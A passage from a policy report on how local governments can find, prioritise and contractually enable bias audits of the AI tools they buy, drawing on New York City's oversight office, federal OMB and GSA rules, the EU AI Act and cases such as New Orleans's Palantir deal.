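The laws also leave the hard questions to the office. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, objected in *Testimony by Dario Maestro* (2024) that the draft bill on standards didn't say what minimum standards a tool should meet. Leaving them out has some merit, since a council can't sensibly write one error-rate limit for both child-welfare scores and parking software. But it means that all three laws depend on the office. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who sponsored two of the bills, said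 when they passed, "Without real staff, oversight becomes a slogan." Until the office has staff, the city has no standards, no assessments and nothing to put on the list.

The city had to create the office by June 2026. In July, City Hall said that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions. By late August it had announced nothing more, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

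Filling the six positions may also take a while. The city had more than 13,000 vacancies that summer, according to a figure from the group Abundance New York cited by BetaNYC (2026). It had also just closed what the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, described as a $12 billion deficit, and in late July he told agencies to find savings of 2.5%, as McDonough reported in *Mamdani orders agencies to find 2.5% savings* (2026). But at $200,000 each, the six posts would cost only about $1 of every $100,000 in the city's $125.8 billion budget.

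Six people with the mix of skills in the illustrative team could do about 26 audits a year, so auditing all 86 tools once would take over three years. That assumes they did nothing else, but the law also requires them to handle complaints, write standards and report to the Council. Many of the 86 tools probably need only a quick look, though. The team could make a real difference, but only if it spent its time on the dozen or so systems that can do the most harm instead of treating every tool alike.

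#### The August 2026 state audit

On August 27 the State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published a follow-up to his 2023 audit of how the city governs AI. In the original audit, his staff had recommended adopting a unified framework for AI, identifying the gaps in existing policies, and introducing policies to close them. In the follow-up, they found that the city's technology office had "partially implemented" all three recommendations.

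The city had written definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to design a process for assessing risks. But it had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools, procedures for data quality, rules on acceptable use, or work on monitoring accuracy and bias, according to Smart Cities Dive. Risk assessments were still voluntary. The city also relied on agencies to report their own tools and had no complete inventory.

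The city's technology office answered the audit by pointing to the record number of tools in its latest annual report. That record could mean that agencies are more open, that they are using more AI, or both, and without an inventory nobody can say how many tools are still missing. Collecting the reports is also a large job. The office told the Council in 2024 that it had worked with 45 agencies in the previous year's round and had asked 24 more offices to join, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024).

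The audit describes the situation in April 2026, two months before the oversight office was due, so it doesn't evaluate the GUARD Act. It does show that the office will take over mostly unfinished paperwork from a unit that could advise agencies but not compel them.

A county elsewhere in the state couldn't count on Albany for help either. DiNapoli's staff reviewed state agencies in 2025 and concluded that New York had no effective framework for governing their AI. He planned to propose a law requiring independent audits of AI systems, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight* (2025).

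#### Builders, but not auditors

A lack of money for technologists was at most part of the problem, because Mamdani found money to hire them for other work. In July 2026 he launched the Public Interest Technology Crew, five teams of engineers, designers, product managers and data experts who will build services inside city agencies. The first team is building a portal for complaints about hard-to-cancel subscriptions, and the Rockefeller Foundation is supporting one of the other teams. *Mayor Mamdani Launches "Public Interest Technology (PIT) Crew"* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) promises working products in months instead of years and gives the teams no role in auditing.

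The programme could still help. It gives the city people who can judge whether a vendor's technical answer makes sense, and auditors can see the code and training data of any tool the city builds itself. But builders shouldn't audit their own products, and a mayor can much more easily hold a press conference about a new portal than about a decision not to buy something. Politicians probably find builders easier to fund than auditors, judging by the launch event for the five teams and the lack of further news about the six positions.

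### Federal technologists after 2025

Mulligan and Bamberger held up two federal in-house technology teams as a model, but neither still exists in its original form. In January 2025 President Trump turned one of them, the US Digital Service, into the US DOGE Service, the base for his cost-cutting drive. In February, 21 of its staff resigned together in protest. On March 1 the General Services Administration closed the other, 18F, which it had classed as non-critical.

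Neither team was created to test software for bias. 18F built software for other agencies and advised them on how to buy it, including how to write contracts that didn't leave them dependent on a supplier. An agency that wanted a second opinion on a vendor's claims could hire 18F. Now it has to find that skill among its own staff or buy it from another company.

The administration has since started hiring again. In August 2025 it set up a National Design Studio to improve government websites, and that December its personnel office announced the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. These recruits could fill some of the gap, but the plan is better suited to building systems than to auditing them. An auditor may need most of the first year to learn an agency's records, which leaves only about a year for audits. Big technology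 companies are also partners in the plan, and a recruit who hopes to work for one of them afterwards may hesitate to fail its product.

Federal policy has meanwhile changed what the remaining staff are likely to test. Under the July 2025 order against "woke AI", a vendor must pay the cost of removing its system if an agency ends the contract because the vendor violated the order's principles of truthfulness and neutrality and didn't fix the violation. A similar clause would be useful to an auditor who finds that a system wrongly flags one group twice as often as another.

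An earlier order, from April 2025, told agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others. An impact ratio measures this difference, and neither order forbids agencies to calculate one. But an official with one evaluator and two tests called "bias" will probably run the one the White House asked for, and may worry that comparing error rates by race will look like the diversity work that the July order condemns. This is a guess about incentives, as nobody seems to have counted how many comparisons between groups agencies have dropped.

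### The case against audit duties

Many people with no interest in protecting a vendor think audit duties do more harm than good. Their first argument is that delay also harms people. If a tool would help a benefits office pay people a week sooner, every month of review means another month's claimants wait an extra week for their money. Delay also costs the agency money. If a system would save $50,000 of caseworkers' time a month, a six-week review costs $75,000, as much as the outside audit fee in the example above. The break-even formula leaves this cost out.

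Farmer raised a version of this worry about New York's office, asking whether it would review tools quickly enough for agencies and leave room for experiments, especially low-risk ones. Ashwini Chhabra, who runs a Cornell Tech fellowship that places skilled staff in city agencies, points to a street-inspection tool that one fellow built with AI for the transportation department. Making such a tool wait for review behind a child-welfare score would waste time.

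Critics can also fairly say that audits often achieve little, and New York's hiring law is a good example. An audit requirement like that costs money, and the resulting audit may make a bad tool look credible. Someone who has seen the law in practice could reasonably prefer to spend the money on more caseworkers.

Delay is a strong argument against auditing every system, but a much weaker one against auditing a few dangerous ones. Government purchases usually take months anyway, and a team that hears about one early can test finalists while the lawyers negotiate. Having no rules can also cause delay. In a statement for the New York City Council, Gutiérrez complained that under the old voluntary guidance, agencies had many times been unable to deploy tools at all. She was promoting her own bill, but it is plausible that a cautious official with no standard to meet will sometimes refuse.

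The complaint about useless audits seems right, but it is only an argument against paying for audits that nobody checks. The best remedy is a competent official to check them, so governments still have the problem of hiring one.

### Remedies governments have tried

Shared offices are the most common answer, and their record is mixed. 18F was supposed to cover its costs by charging the agencies it helped, but in 2016 its parent agency's inspector general found that it had lost over $31 million since its launch two years earlier. If an audit office were funded by fees, agencies could also avoid an unwelcome audit by not ordering one. It is safer to charge each member a fixed contribution, whether or not it requests audits. The counties in the example would each pay a sixth of the $550,000 up front, and only the $20,000 would be charged per audit.

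Universities can supply skilled people for less than consultants charge. Cornell Tech's fellows work inside New York's agencies, and engineering colleges in Gujarat did the surprise checks that kept pollution auditors honest. But students and fellows leave, and professors want to publish, which can be awkward for an agency even though it is useful to others. Colleges therefore look better suited to rechecking an audit team's work than to replacing the team. Foundation money, like Rockefeller's in New York, can start a team, but it is a poor way to pay permanent staff.

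Funding oversight with a set share of contract value would tie its budget to spending on purchases. The General Services Administration similarly charges vendors on its main purchasing schedule 0.75% of their sales to fund the office that runs the schedule. If a state charged vendors 1% of the value of their AI contracts, it would need $55 million in contracts a year to pay for the small team above, before the extra cost of each audit. That may be realistic for a big state but clearly not for a single county.

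The levy is flawed because the auditors' income rises when agencies buy more AI and falls when they turn a system down. A state could avoid this by paying the levy into a general fund and setting the team's budget for several years at a time. Price is also a poor measure of risk. A free chatbot raises no levy money, and a cheap risk score can do more damage than an expensive payroll system, so the team would have to be free to spend its budget wherever the risk is greatest.

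## Finding the purchases that need an audit

An audit team can test only the systems it knows about. Many AI tools never appear in the agency's file of tenders (purchases for which companies bid openly), which is the easiest place to look.

### Routes that avoid a tender

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 city employees about how their cities acquire AI in practice. They started with professional contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in three more. Each employee described an example purchase in an interview lasting 60 to 90 minutes. Two researchers coded each transcript, and the team compared the interviews with the cities' purchasing handbooks.

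Cities appear to get AI most often without a formal tender. Nobody counted the purchases, so this conclusion is based on what a small group of employees had noticed. But the routes they described are ordinary parts of American purchasing rules, so other cities probably have them too.

Small purchases are the simplest route around procurement review. Below a certain price, employees can buy what they like with a government purchasing card. One procurement director said cities set these limits to "triage risk", assuming that the riskiest projects cost the most. An IT leader in another city said that below a five-figure sum, the city could barely see what its departments were buying.

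Free tools and trials avoid the price limit. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its maker. A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated. This saves months, but the city often accepts the terms unchanged. It then has no right to test the system if the first government did not ask for one.

Sometimes a vendor adds AI features to software the city already uses, so there is no purchase to audit. Several employees had struggled to switch such features off, and one city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. This makes it easy to lose track of the AI a city has. One employee said their city had "never purchased anything AI related", but colleagues said it had.

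### A gift to the New Orleans police

Donations can hide much riskier systems. In February 2012, Mayor Mitch Landrieu of New Orleans signed an agreement that gave the city free use of software from Palantir, a data-analysis company. Police licences and support for such software can cost millions of dollars a year. According to an investigation published by Type Investigations (2018), the police used Palantir's software to trace connections between people through social media, gang records, jail phone calls and the cards that officers fill in when they stop someone. They listed about 3,900 people they considered most at risk of involvement in gun violence, as attackers or victims. They used the software's results to choose people for a programme that combined offers of job training with threats of prosecution.

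An auditor would have started with the cards. Officers filled in more than 70,000 of them in 2011 and 2012, including for stops that led to no arrest, and the police chief used the number of cards to judge officers' performance. The more often officers stopped someone, the more chances that person had to be linked to a shooting. If officers stopped one group more than others, the list could have reproduced that pattern, but the public and the council didn't know enough to ask whether it did.

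The agreement never went through public procurement. The president of the city council and the head of its criminal justice committee learned of it from the reporter. In *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025) attribute this to the deal being a gift, since without a payment it didn't trigger the usual checks. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because the New Orleans council doesn't approve police contracts anyway. But a paid contract might have appeared in the budget, where a council member could have asked about it.

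New Orleans's predictive policing programme with Palantir wasn't strictly a secret. An ACLU writer had heard a presentation about it at a conference, and argued that the council's ignorance of it showed the need for a regular process for bringing such programmes before elected officials. The city extended the deal three times without such a process. Two weeks after the investigation appeared, the mayor's office said it would not renew the deal, according to Type Investigations' *New Orleans Ends Its Palantir Predictive Policing Program* (2018).

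### Building the inventory

The team should first list the AI tools the agency already uses. Many never went through a tender, so the team should search purchasing card statements, gift letters, research agreements with universities, and the IT department's records of which software staff log in to. It should also ask current vendors what AI features they have added since the agency signed their contracts.

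OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) is a good model for the inventory entries. OMB asks federal agencies to include AI built into other software, and to include a system when in doubt. Each entry covers the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its vendor, and any demographic variables the model uses. Agencies can report routine uses such as meeting transcription in bulk, unless a particular use is high-impact. A local team should add how the government acquired the tool and which official is responsible for it.

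Surveying agencies isn't enough, as California found. A 2023 law requires the state to list its "high-risk" automated systems every year. In the first round, nearly 200 state bodies reported none, according to CalMatters (2025), although the state was using algorithms to predict which prisoners would reoffend. The California Department of Technology's second report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), listed six in use. One was COMPAS, the score at issue in the Wisconsin sentencing case. California's prisons had used it for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

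The department credited closer questioning for the difference. It asked agencies whether the feature was switched on, whether it materially affected people, in which areas of life, and whether staff acted on the output at once or used it in a longer review. These are good questions, but the department says it held its follow-up meetings with agencies that had reported a high-risk system. There were ten of these, and six then withdrew their entries. At least one withdrawal looks right, since the tool analysed legislative bills. But the process was better at removing systems from the list than at finding missing ones. A team should put the same questions to a random sample of the departments that answered "none".

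An inventory also goes out of date, so the agency needs to ask about AI at every purchase, renewal and major update, and to count gifts and free trials as purchases. The question should avoid the term "AI", because people disagree about what it covers. The agency could instead ask, "Does this product score, rank, match, flag or predict anything about people, or write anything about them, and what will staff do with the result?" To decide which updates are major, the agency can borrow a test from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an OMB memorandum usually called M-25-21. It treats a modification as significant if it changes the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading.

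Someone has to review purchases to find the ones that need an audit. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, anything involving a vendor goes through a central review, even a donation. Another city built its AI review into the online system that employees already use for purchases. Finding the purchases is harder in cities where the police and schools buy their own software, and the audit team may have to rely on card statements and IT records.

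### Sorting by what could go wrong

A full audit takes about a month, so the team has to choose. Four things matter most:

- **Stakes:** what a person could lose if the system is wrong about them.
- **Reversibility:** whether someone can put the mistake right in time. California's prisons also use a reoffending score that the corrections department cannot change. A prisoner who disputes it has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record.
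- **Numbers:** how many people the system affects in a year.
- **Weight:** how often staff simply do what the output suggests.

The level of audit should depend first on what people could lose. If nobody could lose money, a job, a home, their liberty or a service they need, the system needs no bias audit. If somebody could, but staff check each output against other evidence and can fix mistakes quickly, a short test is enough. Every other system gets a full audit, starting with those that affect the most people. This rule is better than scoring each factor and adding up the scores, because a system that could make a few people lose their homes might then score below one that slightly annoys thousands.

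Suppose the county has acquired three products. All the details are invented:

| Product and use | How it arrived | Possible loss | Can staff fix a mistake in time? | Weight | People a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription tool, staff meetings | Free trial | Very little | Yes | Low | 300 | None |
| Same tool, benefit interviews | Free trial | Housing support, if it mishears an answer | Yes, caseworkers check the transcript with the claimant | Moderate | 2,000 | Short test |
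| Benefits-fraud score | Tender | Time, possibly rent money | Often not | High, as investigators open every flagged claim | 12,000 | Full audit |
| Résumé ranker | Update to existing personnel software | A job | Not once the post is filled | High, as recruiters read only the top 30 | 900 | Full audit |

The transcription tool appears twice because the risk depends on what staff do with it. For the interviews, the team could spend two days comparing transcripts with recordings for, say, 100 claimants with different accents. A sample that small would reveal only a large gap between groups, but that would be enough to justify a full audit. The fraud score is first in the queue because it affects the most people. A team that looked only at tenders would have found the fraud score but missed the ranker.

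### Systems the law already singles out

OMB has already identified some of the AI uses that need closer review at federal agencies. Under M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, people's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including fraud detection in government services, screening for federal jobs, and police risk assessments of individuals. A federal agency would therefore have to presume that a tool like the county's fraud score or résumé ranker is high-impact, but the memorandum doesn't bind the county.

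Agencies have to test high-impact AI before using it, write an impact assessment, keep monitoring the system, and offer people a human review. They had until April 3, 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, about 12% of the total.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar category, "high-risk", with two branches. The first, Annex III, covers stand-alone systems in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. It also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who can get or keep benefits. The résumé ranker clearly falls under Annex III, and the fraud score probably does if officials cut or reclaim benefits because of it. The second branch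 covers AI inside products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, as National Law Review reports. The duties for AI inside regulated products now start on August 2, 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

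The duty that matters most to a public body is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which applies to most Annex III systems. As the EU adopted it in 2024, the article requires the body to set out, before first use:

- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often
- the groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they could suffer
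- how staff will oversee the system
- what the body will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The body then has to notify the national authority that supervises the market. Like other impact assessments, this one doesn't require a bias audit. In similar cases, the body can rely on an assessment the vendor has already carried out. An agency could answer these questions now instead of waiting until December 2027, and use the answers to sort its inventory.

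### How sorting goes wrong

The American definition of high-impact AI depends on whether the AI is the "principal basis" for a decision. Agencies decided that 110 uses on the presumed list weren't high-impact, and many said this was because the AI didn't meet that test, a Brookings researcher told FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, said it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

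The damage looks limited so far. Brookings matched uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 of those previously labelled risky kept a high-impact label, while 32 lost it. But nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, which are among the systems an auditor would most want to keep. Friedler's wording would cover many harmless tools, though a later sorting step can remove them. An agency can also check how its staff use a tool in practice. If the county's recruiters open only the first 30 of 300 applications, the ranking is the principal basis for rejecting the other 270, even if, according to the manual, a person makes every decision.

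Other gaps come from how policies define the technology or the harm. M-25-21 excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so a fraud score that a consultant wrote by hand could flag one group twice as often as another and still not count as AI. The six areas of life listed in California's law don't include tax.

A federal agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would seriously impede the agency's critical work, but so far agencies have rarely done this. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found one waiver, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos that wasn't labelled high-impact. Agencies more often removed the label. Around the April deadline, the Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records system. These changes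 may well be correct, since an office assistant usually isn't used to score risk. But a waiver requires a written risk assessment and a yearly renewal, so removing the label can be an easier way to avoid a safeguard.

Limited pilots are also exempt from the safeguards, which is reasonable as long as they end. New Orleans kept its free software for six years. A pilot should have an end date, and if it is extended, the government should decide again whether it needs an audit.

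In Europe, the vendor makes the initial decision about whether its system is high-risk. It can decide that an Annex III system isn't high-risk because the system only performs a narrow or preparatory task. It must then document that assessment and make an entry in a public database, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company. The Act doesn't allow this exemption for systems that profile people, so the maker of a résumé ranker would have trouble claiming it. The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that aren't, according to Malta's data protection authority (IDPC, *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). Even an honest vendor may classify its system wrongly, because it can't know that a county has started to use its meeting software for benefit interviews.

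Even when an inventory labels a system correctly, its entry can be falsely reassuring. In California's inventory, the corrections department's entry for COMPAS has a heading for audits of accuracy, bias and discrimination. Under it, the California Department of Technology reports that staff can override the score. The entry also mentions periodic validation studies, but it gives no error rates by race or sex. An inventory, or a public list of assessed systems like the one New York City's GUARD Act requires, should therefore include the date and results of each system's last bias test, and show a blank field if there hasn't been one.

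## Contract terms that make an audit possible

The county's fraud score and résumé ranker both need full audits, and whether the county can carry them out depends largely on its contracts. The county should put its audit terms in the request for proposals and have each bidder price them separately. For the ranker, which arrived in a software update, the next chance to add them is the contract renewal.

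Two federal texts contain much of the wording a local agency could borrow. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), also known as memorandum M-25-22, lists the terms that federal agencies must put into AI contracts. It applies to tenders issued since the end of September 2025 and to contracts renewed since then. The other is a clause that the General Services Administration (GSA) has required in its new contracts since October 19, 2026, and it covers only products that rely on a language model. A federal agency that buys a chatbot through GSA therefore gets both sets of terms. A conventional fraud score can do far more harm than a chatbot, but an agency that buys one gets only the memorandum's terms.

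### A test copy of the product

A test copy is a separate installation of the system with the same version, settings and cut-off score that staff use. The auditor can feed cases into it without affecting anyone's real claim. Without a test copy, the county can't compare two finalists' products on the same past claims, or check a repair before it reaches claimants.

A vendor can easily supply a test copy that behaves differently from the deployed system. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post for technology buyers, warns that a buyer learns little about the service its staff will use from a demonstration on a separate model. GSA's clause gives the government the right to test the system as deployed and configured for its users. Under the March 2026 draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the contractor "must provide"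 the tools for automated tests. According to Zava, the final clause requires only best efforts. A county writing its own contract should use the March wording.

Under M-25-22, agencies must run independent evaluations on data they have defined themselves, and the vendor should not have access to those data, because a vendor that has seen the test cases can tune its product to pass. If the product runs on the vendor's computers, the agency has to send the test cases there, so the contract should forbid the vendor to keep or study them.

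The contract also has to give the auditor the design records needed to explain a gap. A vendor will probably want an exemption for trade secrets. GSA's June draft exempted source code, model weights and trade secrets in general, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Exempting code and weights does little harm to a bias audit, but "trade secrets" is much vaguer, and a vendor could claim that it covers the outcome its model predicts. The county can prevent this by listing the records that don't count as secret: the predicted outcome, the list of inputs, the source and dates of the training data, the cut-off, and any earlier test results.

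A test copy should be cheap, since the vendor needs one for its own developers. A flat price avoids charges per case, which can add up. At a hypothetical 5 cents per case, scoring 10,000 old claims would cost $500, and scoring 50 altered versions of each, to see which facts change the score, would cost $25,000.

### The right to audit, and who pays

Without an audit right, the county can test only while the vendor cooperates. Under M-25-22, a contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year, and the vendor must provide the access and time needed. The agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must then monitor them closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, "if practicable". A county should leave out that qualifier, because a vendor could use it to argue that its test is impracticable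 to reproduce.

A vendor can accept an audit right and still make it nearly useless by asking for 60 days' notice, a limit of one audit per contract, or a veto over the choice of auditor. A veto would bring back the lenient auditors the county was trying to avoid. Less obviously, an employee who clicks "I agree" during an update may accept online terms that contradict the signed contract. GSA's final clause overrides such terms, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A county can do the same by adding one sentence to its own contract.

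In commercial contracts, the side that asks for an audit often pays for it unless the auditor finds a serious breach. That gives the vendor another reason to dispute every finding. It seems simpler for the county to pay the auditor a fee fixed in advance and for the vendor to include a set amount of its engineers' time in the price. Forty hours at $200 an hour, for example, would add $8,000 per audit. The vendor should also pay for the retest if its product fails a limit in the contract.

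### Decision logs

A decision log is a record of what the system did in each case and what happened next. For the county's fraud score, one entry could look like this. All the values are invented:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "1.0",
  "claim_key": "c7f19a",
  "scored_on": "2027-03-02",
  "product_version": "4.2.1",
  "inputs": {
    "household_size": 4,
    "monthly_income": 2150,
    "monthly_rent": 1180,
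    "months_at_address": 7
  },
  "score": 0.73,
  "threshold": 0.70,
  "flagged": true,
  "staff_action": "investigated",
  "checked_result": "claim_correct",
  "checked_on": "2027-04-11"
}
```

The entry records a false positive.

To compute an impact ratio, the county needs only `claim_key`, `flagged` and the claimant's group. The group isn't in the log because the vendor doesn't need it. The county keeps it in its own table and matches that table to the log by `claim_key`. With `checked_result`, the county can also calculate false positive rates.

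With `score` and `threshold`, the county can work out what would have happened at a higher cut-off without involving the vendor. If it had set the threshold at 0.75, it would not have investigated this claimant. A lower cut-off is harder to simulate unless the county also checked a random sample of claims, because it would bring in claims that nobody investigated. `product_version` separates decisions made before an update from those made after it, and `staff_action` shows how often investigators overrule the score.

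The same log helps the county replace the vendor. The county could give a competitor the `inputs` from thousands of old claims, withhold the results, and compare the competitor's scores with `checked_result`. If the old vendor keeps the inputs, the county has to collect them again.

The log must include the claims that the system did not flag. A vendor may offer only a list of alerts, which lacks the denominators needed to calculate rates. The vendor must also keep the log long enough to match each score to the result of the investigation. In the example, the investigator finished 40 days after the system scored the claim, so the county could not match the result to a log deleted after 30 days. At 2 kilobytes per claim, the county's 12,000 claims a year take up only 24 megabytes, so storage space doesn't justify leaving claims out or deleting them early. The main costs are the vendor's programming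 time and the security needed for records of people's incomes and rents.

GSA's clause calls for a different kind of log, which Zava describes as a summary of the system's intermediate actions, the models it used, the sources it retrieved and the access human reviewers had, to the extent that the system performs and records these things. Such a log can help someone investigate one bad answer from a chatbot. It doesn't include the agency's final decision about a person, so an auditor couldn't compute an impact ratio from it.

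Contractors have a stronger objection to logs of intermediate steps than to the entry shown above. IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026) argues that these logs capture the contractor's proprietary logic, since the contractor's instructions and the government's data go into the model together. That is plausible for a product whose value lies in its instructions. But the county's log contains no instructions or reasoning, so a contractor can't use the same argument to withhold it.

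### Results by group

If the county has good logs, it can calculate results by group itself. Requiring the vendor to report these results is still useful before signing, when the county has no logs, and for groups so small that the vendor can measure them only by combining cases from many customers.

The federal texts do little to make bias audits possible. M-25-22 requires monitoring of "performance, risks, and effectiveness" but does not require breaking the results down by race, sex or age. In the March draft of its clause, GSA listed "known biases" among the things a contractor must document on request, and gave as examples commercial, political or personal considerations, advertising, endorsements and corrupt interests. A vendor could answer that request in full without comparing results between groups of people.

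A local agency can write a more exact term that requires the vendor to supply four counts for each group the agency names: faulty and correct claims that the system flagged, and faulty and correct claims that it didn't. Counts are better than percentages because several counties can add theirs together and a reader can see when a rate is based on only six people. The main difficulty is finding out which group each person belongs to, which the vendor often doesn't know. The county may have to supply that information or build a set of test cases that includes it.

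### Notice of changes and fixed versions

An audit applies to one version of a product, so the contract has to control when the vendor can replace it.

Under GSA's clause, as Will quotes it, a contractor has seven calendar days to report a "material change that materially increases" output bias. The March draft covered any change that materially increased bias, so the final version also lets a vendor argue that the change itself was not material. A bigger weakness is that the seven days begin when the vendor identifies the problem, as Zava points out, and not when it makes the change. If the county's vendor updated the fraud score, noticed the effect 40 days later and reported it a week after that, the new version would have scored about 1,500 claims by then. A vendor that never compares results across groups would not identify the problem and so would not have to report it.

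A term that fixes the version would protect the county better. The vendor could not change the model, its settings or the default cut-off without giving 30 days' notice and a test copy of the new version, except to repair an urgent security flaw. M-25-22 encourages agencies to go further and require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. It also tells them to consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features. The county missed the résumé ranker because the vendor added it without such notice.

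When GSA's contractors plan to replace a model, they must use reasonable efforts to let the government try the new model alongside the old one, with at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor version. A full audit takes about a month, so 15 days is enough only for a team that already has its test cases and scripts.

Many vendors don't control when a model is retired, because they build on another company's model. On September 30, 2026, for example, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one of its Claude models. GSA's clause gives the contractor five business days to pass on a supplier's notice of such a decision. A county should get the same promise and ask to see the original notice.

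If the contract freezes the software version, the vendor has to maintain old software for one customer and will charge for it. The customer may also miss real improvements, as British police did with their 2020 face recognition software. The frozen version should therefore have an expiry date, after which the county has to test and accept a newer one.

### Confidentiality that leaves room to publish

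An agency that can't publish its findings loses the best check on its own temptation to hide them. M-25-22 is weak on this point. It bars contracts from stopping agencies from "internally disclosing" how a vendor tests its product or what the tests found, but it doesn't mention publication. In the March draft of its clause, GSA promised to keep contractors' confidential documents secret unless the law required otherwise. But it treated the government's own benchmarks, test data and methods as government data, so an agency had a good claim to publish what it had measured itself.

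Amsterdam wrote standard terms for buying algorithms several years before the EU had an AI law. They distinguish more clearly between information about the choices and data behind a system, explanations for the people it affects, and technical details such as source code. The terms provide roughly what the Houston teachers needed, because a vendor may have to show the technical details to an auditor but can insist that they remain confidential.

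The EU's model clauses grew out of Amsterdam's terms. The 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest, and agencies can use either or neither. The full version follows the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias, build in automatic logging and, where appropriate, describe how well the system performs for particular groups. Those duties take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, so until then a European agency that wants them has to write them into its contracts. The clauses leave price and liability to the main contract, so an agency that attaches them still has to decide what a vendor owes for a breach.

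The county's contract would need only one sentence on publication, providing that nothing in the agreement prevents the agency from publishing selection rates, error rates and case counts by group, along with the product's name, version and threshold. The vendor could fairly have ten working days to point out factual errors, but it should not be able to veto publication.

### Companies behind the vendor

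The company that signs the contract may have built only the top layer of the product, and so may have no records about the language model underneath. Lawyers call a term that passes duties on to suppliers a "flowdown".

GSA tried three versions of this. The March version made the contractor responsible for every company whose AI it used. The June draft divided suppliers into four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider), each with its own duties. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that those duties would have reached companies that might not be party to the main contract. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, called this flowdown of duties "unworkable" for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The objection is fair, because such a developer may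 not know who its users are and has no contract with them.

The final clause applies the duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this limit, in a line Will quotes: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The principle makes sense for privacy, the clause's main purpose. It suits a bias audit less well, because the company that trained a model may hold the only records of the training without ever handling the government's data.

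The county can't force a large model developer to open its files, but before signing a contract it can require the vendor to disclose which outside models it uses, which records it can and can't obtain, and which group comparisons it has run on the finished product. A bidder with better access then has an advantage over one with none, and the county knows what information it will have to do without.

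### Suspension, repair and termination

A vendor can dismiss an audit finding by replying that the product works as designed, so the contract should define failure in numbers. For example, it could cap the share of correct claims that the county investigates at 1.5 times the reference group's share, for any group with at least 400 correct claims. The vendor would be in breach in the earlier example, where Group B's rate was 2.1 times Group A's. But a vendor could also meet the limit by wrongly flagging more people in Group A, so the county also needs a ceiling on the overall rate, which was 8.5% in the example. Both limits are policy choices that officials should be ready to defend in public.

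After a failure, the vendor would have a fixed time, say 60 days, to repair the product while the county withholds part of the fee. The county would retest the repaired version and could end the contract without penalty if it failed again. A vendor will usually prefer to promise "commercially reasonable efforts" to address concerns, which it can satisfy by holding meetings. It may also charge more for accepting a numerical limit, which is fair because the county's own data affect the result. Limiting the promise to an agreed set of test cases reduces the vendor's risk but also gives the county less protection.

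GSA's final clause lets the government suspend use of a language model "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. A finding of serious fault can still cost the agency money. If the government ends an order for cause, the contractor is liable for shutdown costs only up to 25% of the order's value. On a $400,000 order with $150,000 in shutdown costs, the contractor owes $100,000 and the agency pays the remaining $50,000.

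### Exports, modules and lock-in

An agency is locked in when leaving a vendor would cost so much that the agency can't credibly threaten to do so. Lock-in can make a contractual right to audit worthless, even if the audit itself goes perfectly.

Suppose an audit finds that the fraud score treats one group unfairly. The repair would cost the vendor $80,000 and would be worth $200,000 to the county. If moving to another product costs $600,000, the county won't move over this problem, and the vendor knows it. The vendor can refuse the repair, or charge almost $200,000 for it. If better contract terms cut the cost of moving to $120,000, the vendor can't charge more than that, and may do the repair for nothing to keep the customer. (This assumes that a competitor sells a product without the same fault, which the county would have to test.)

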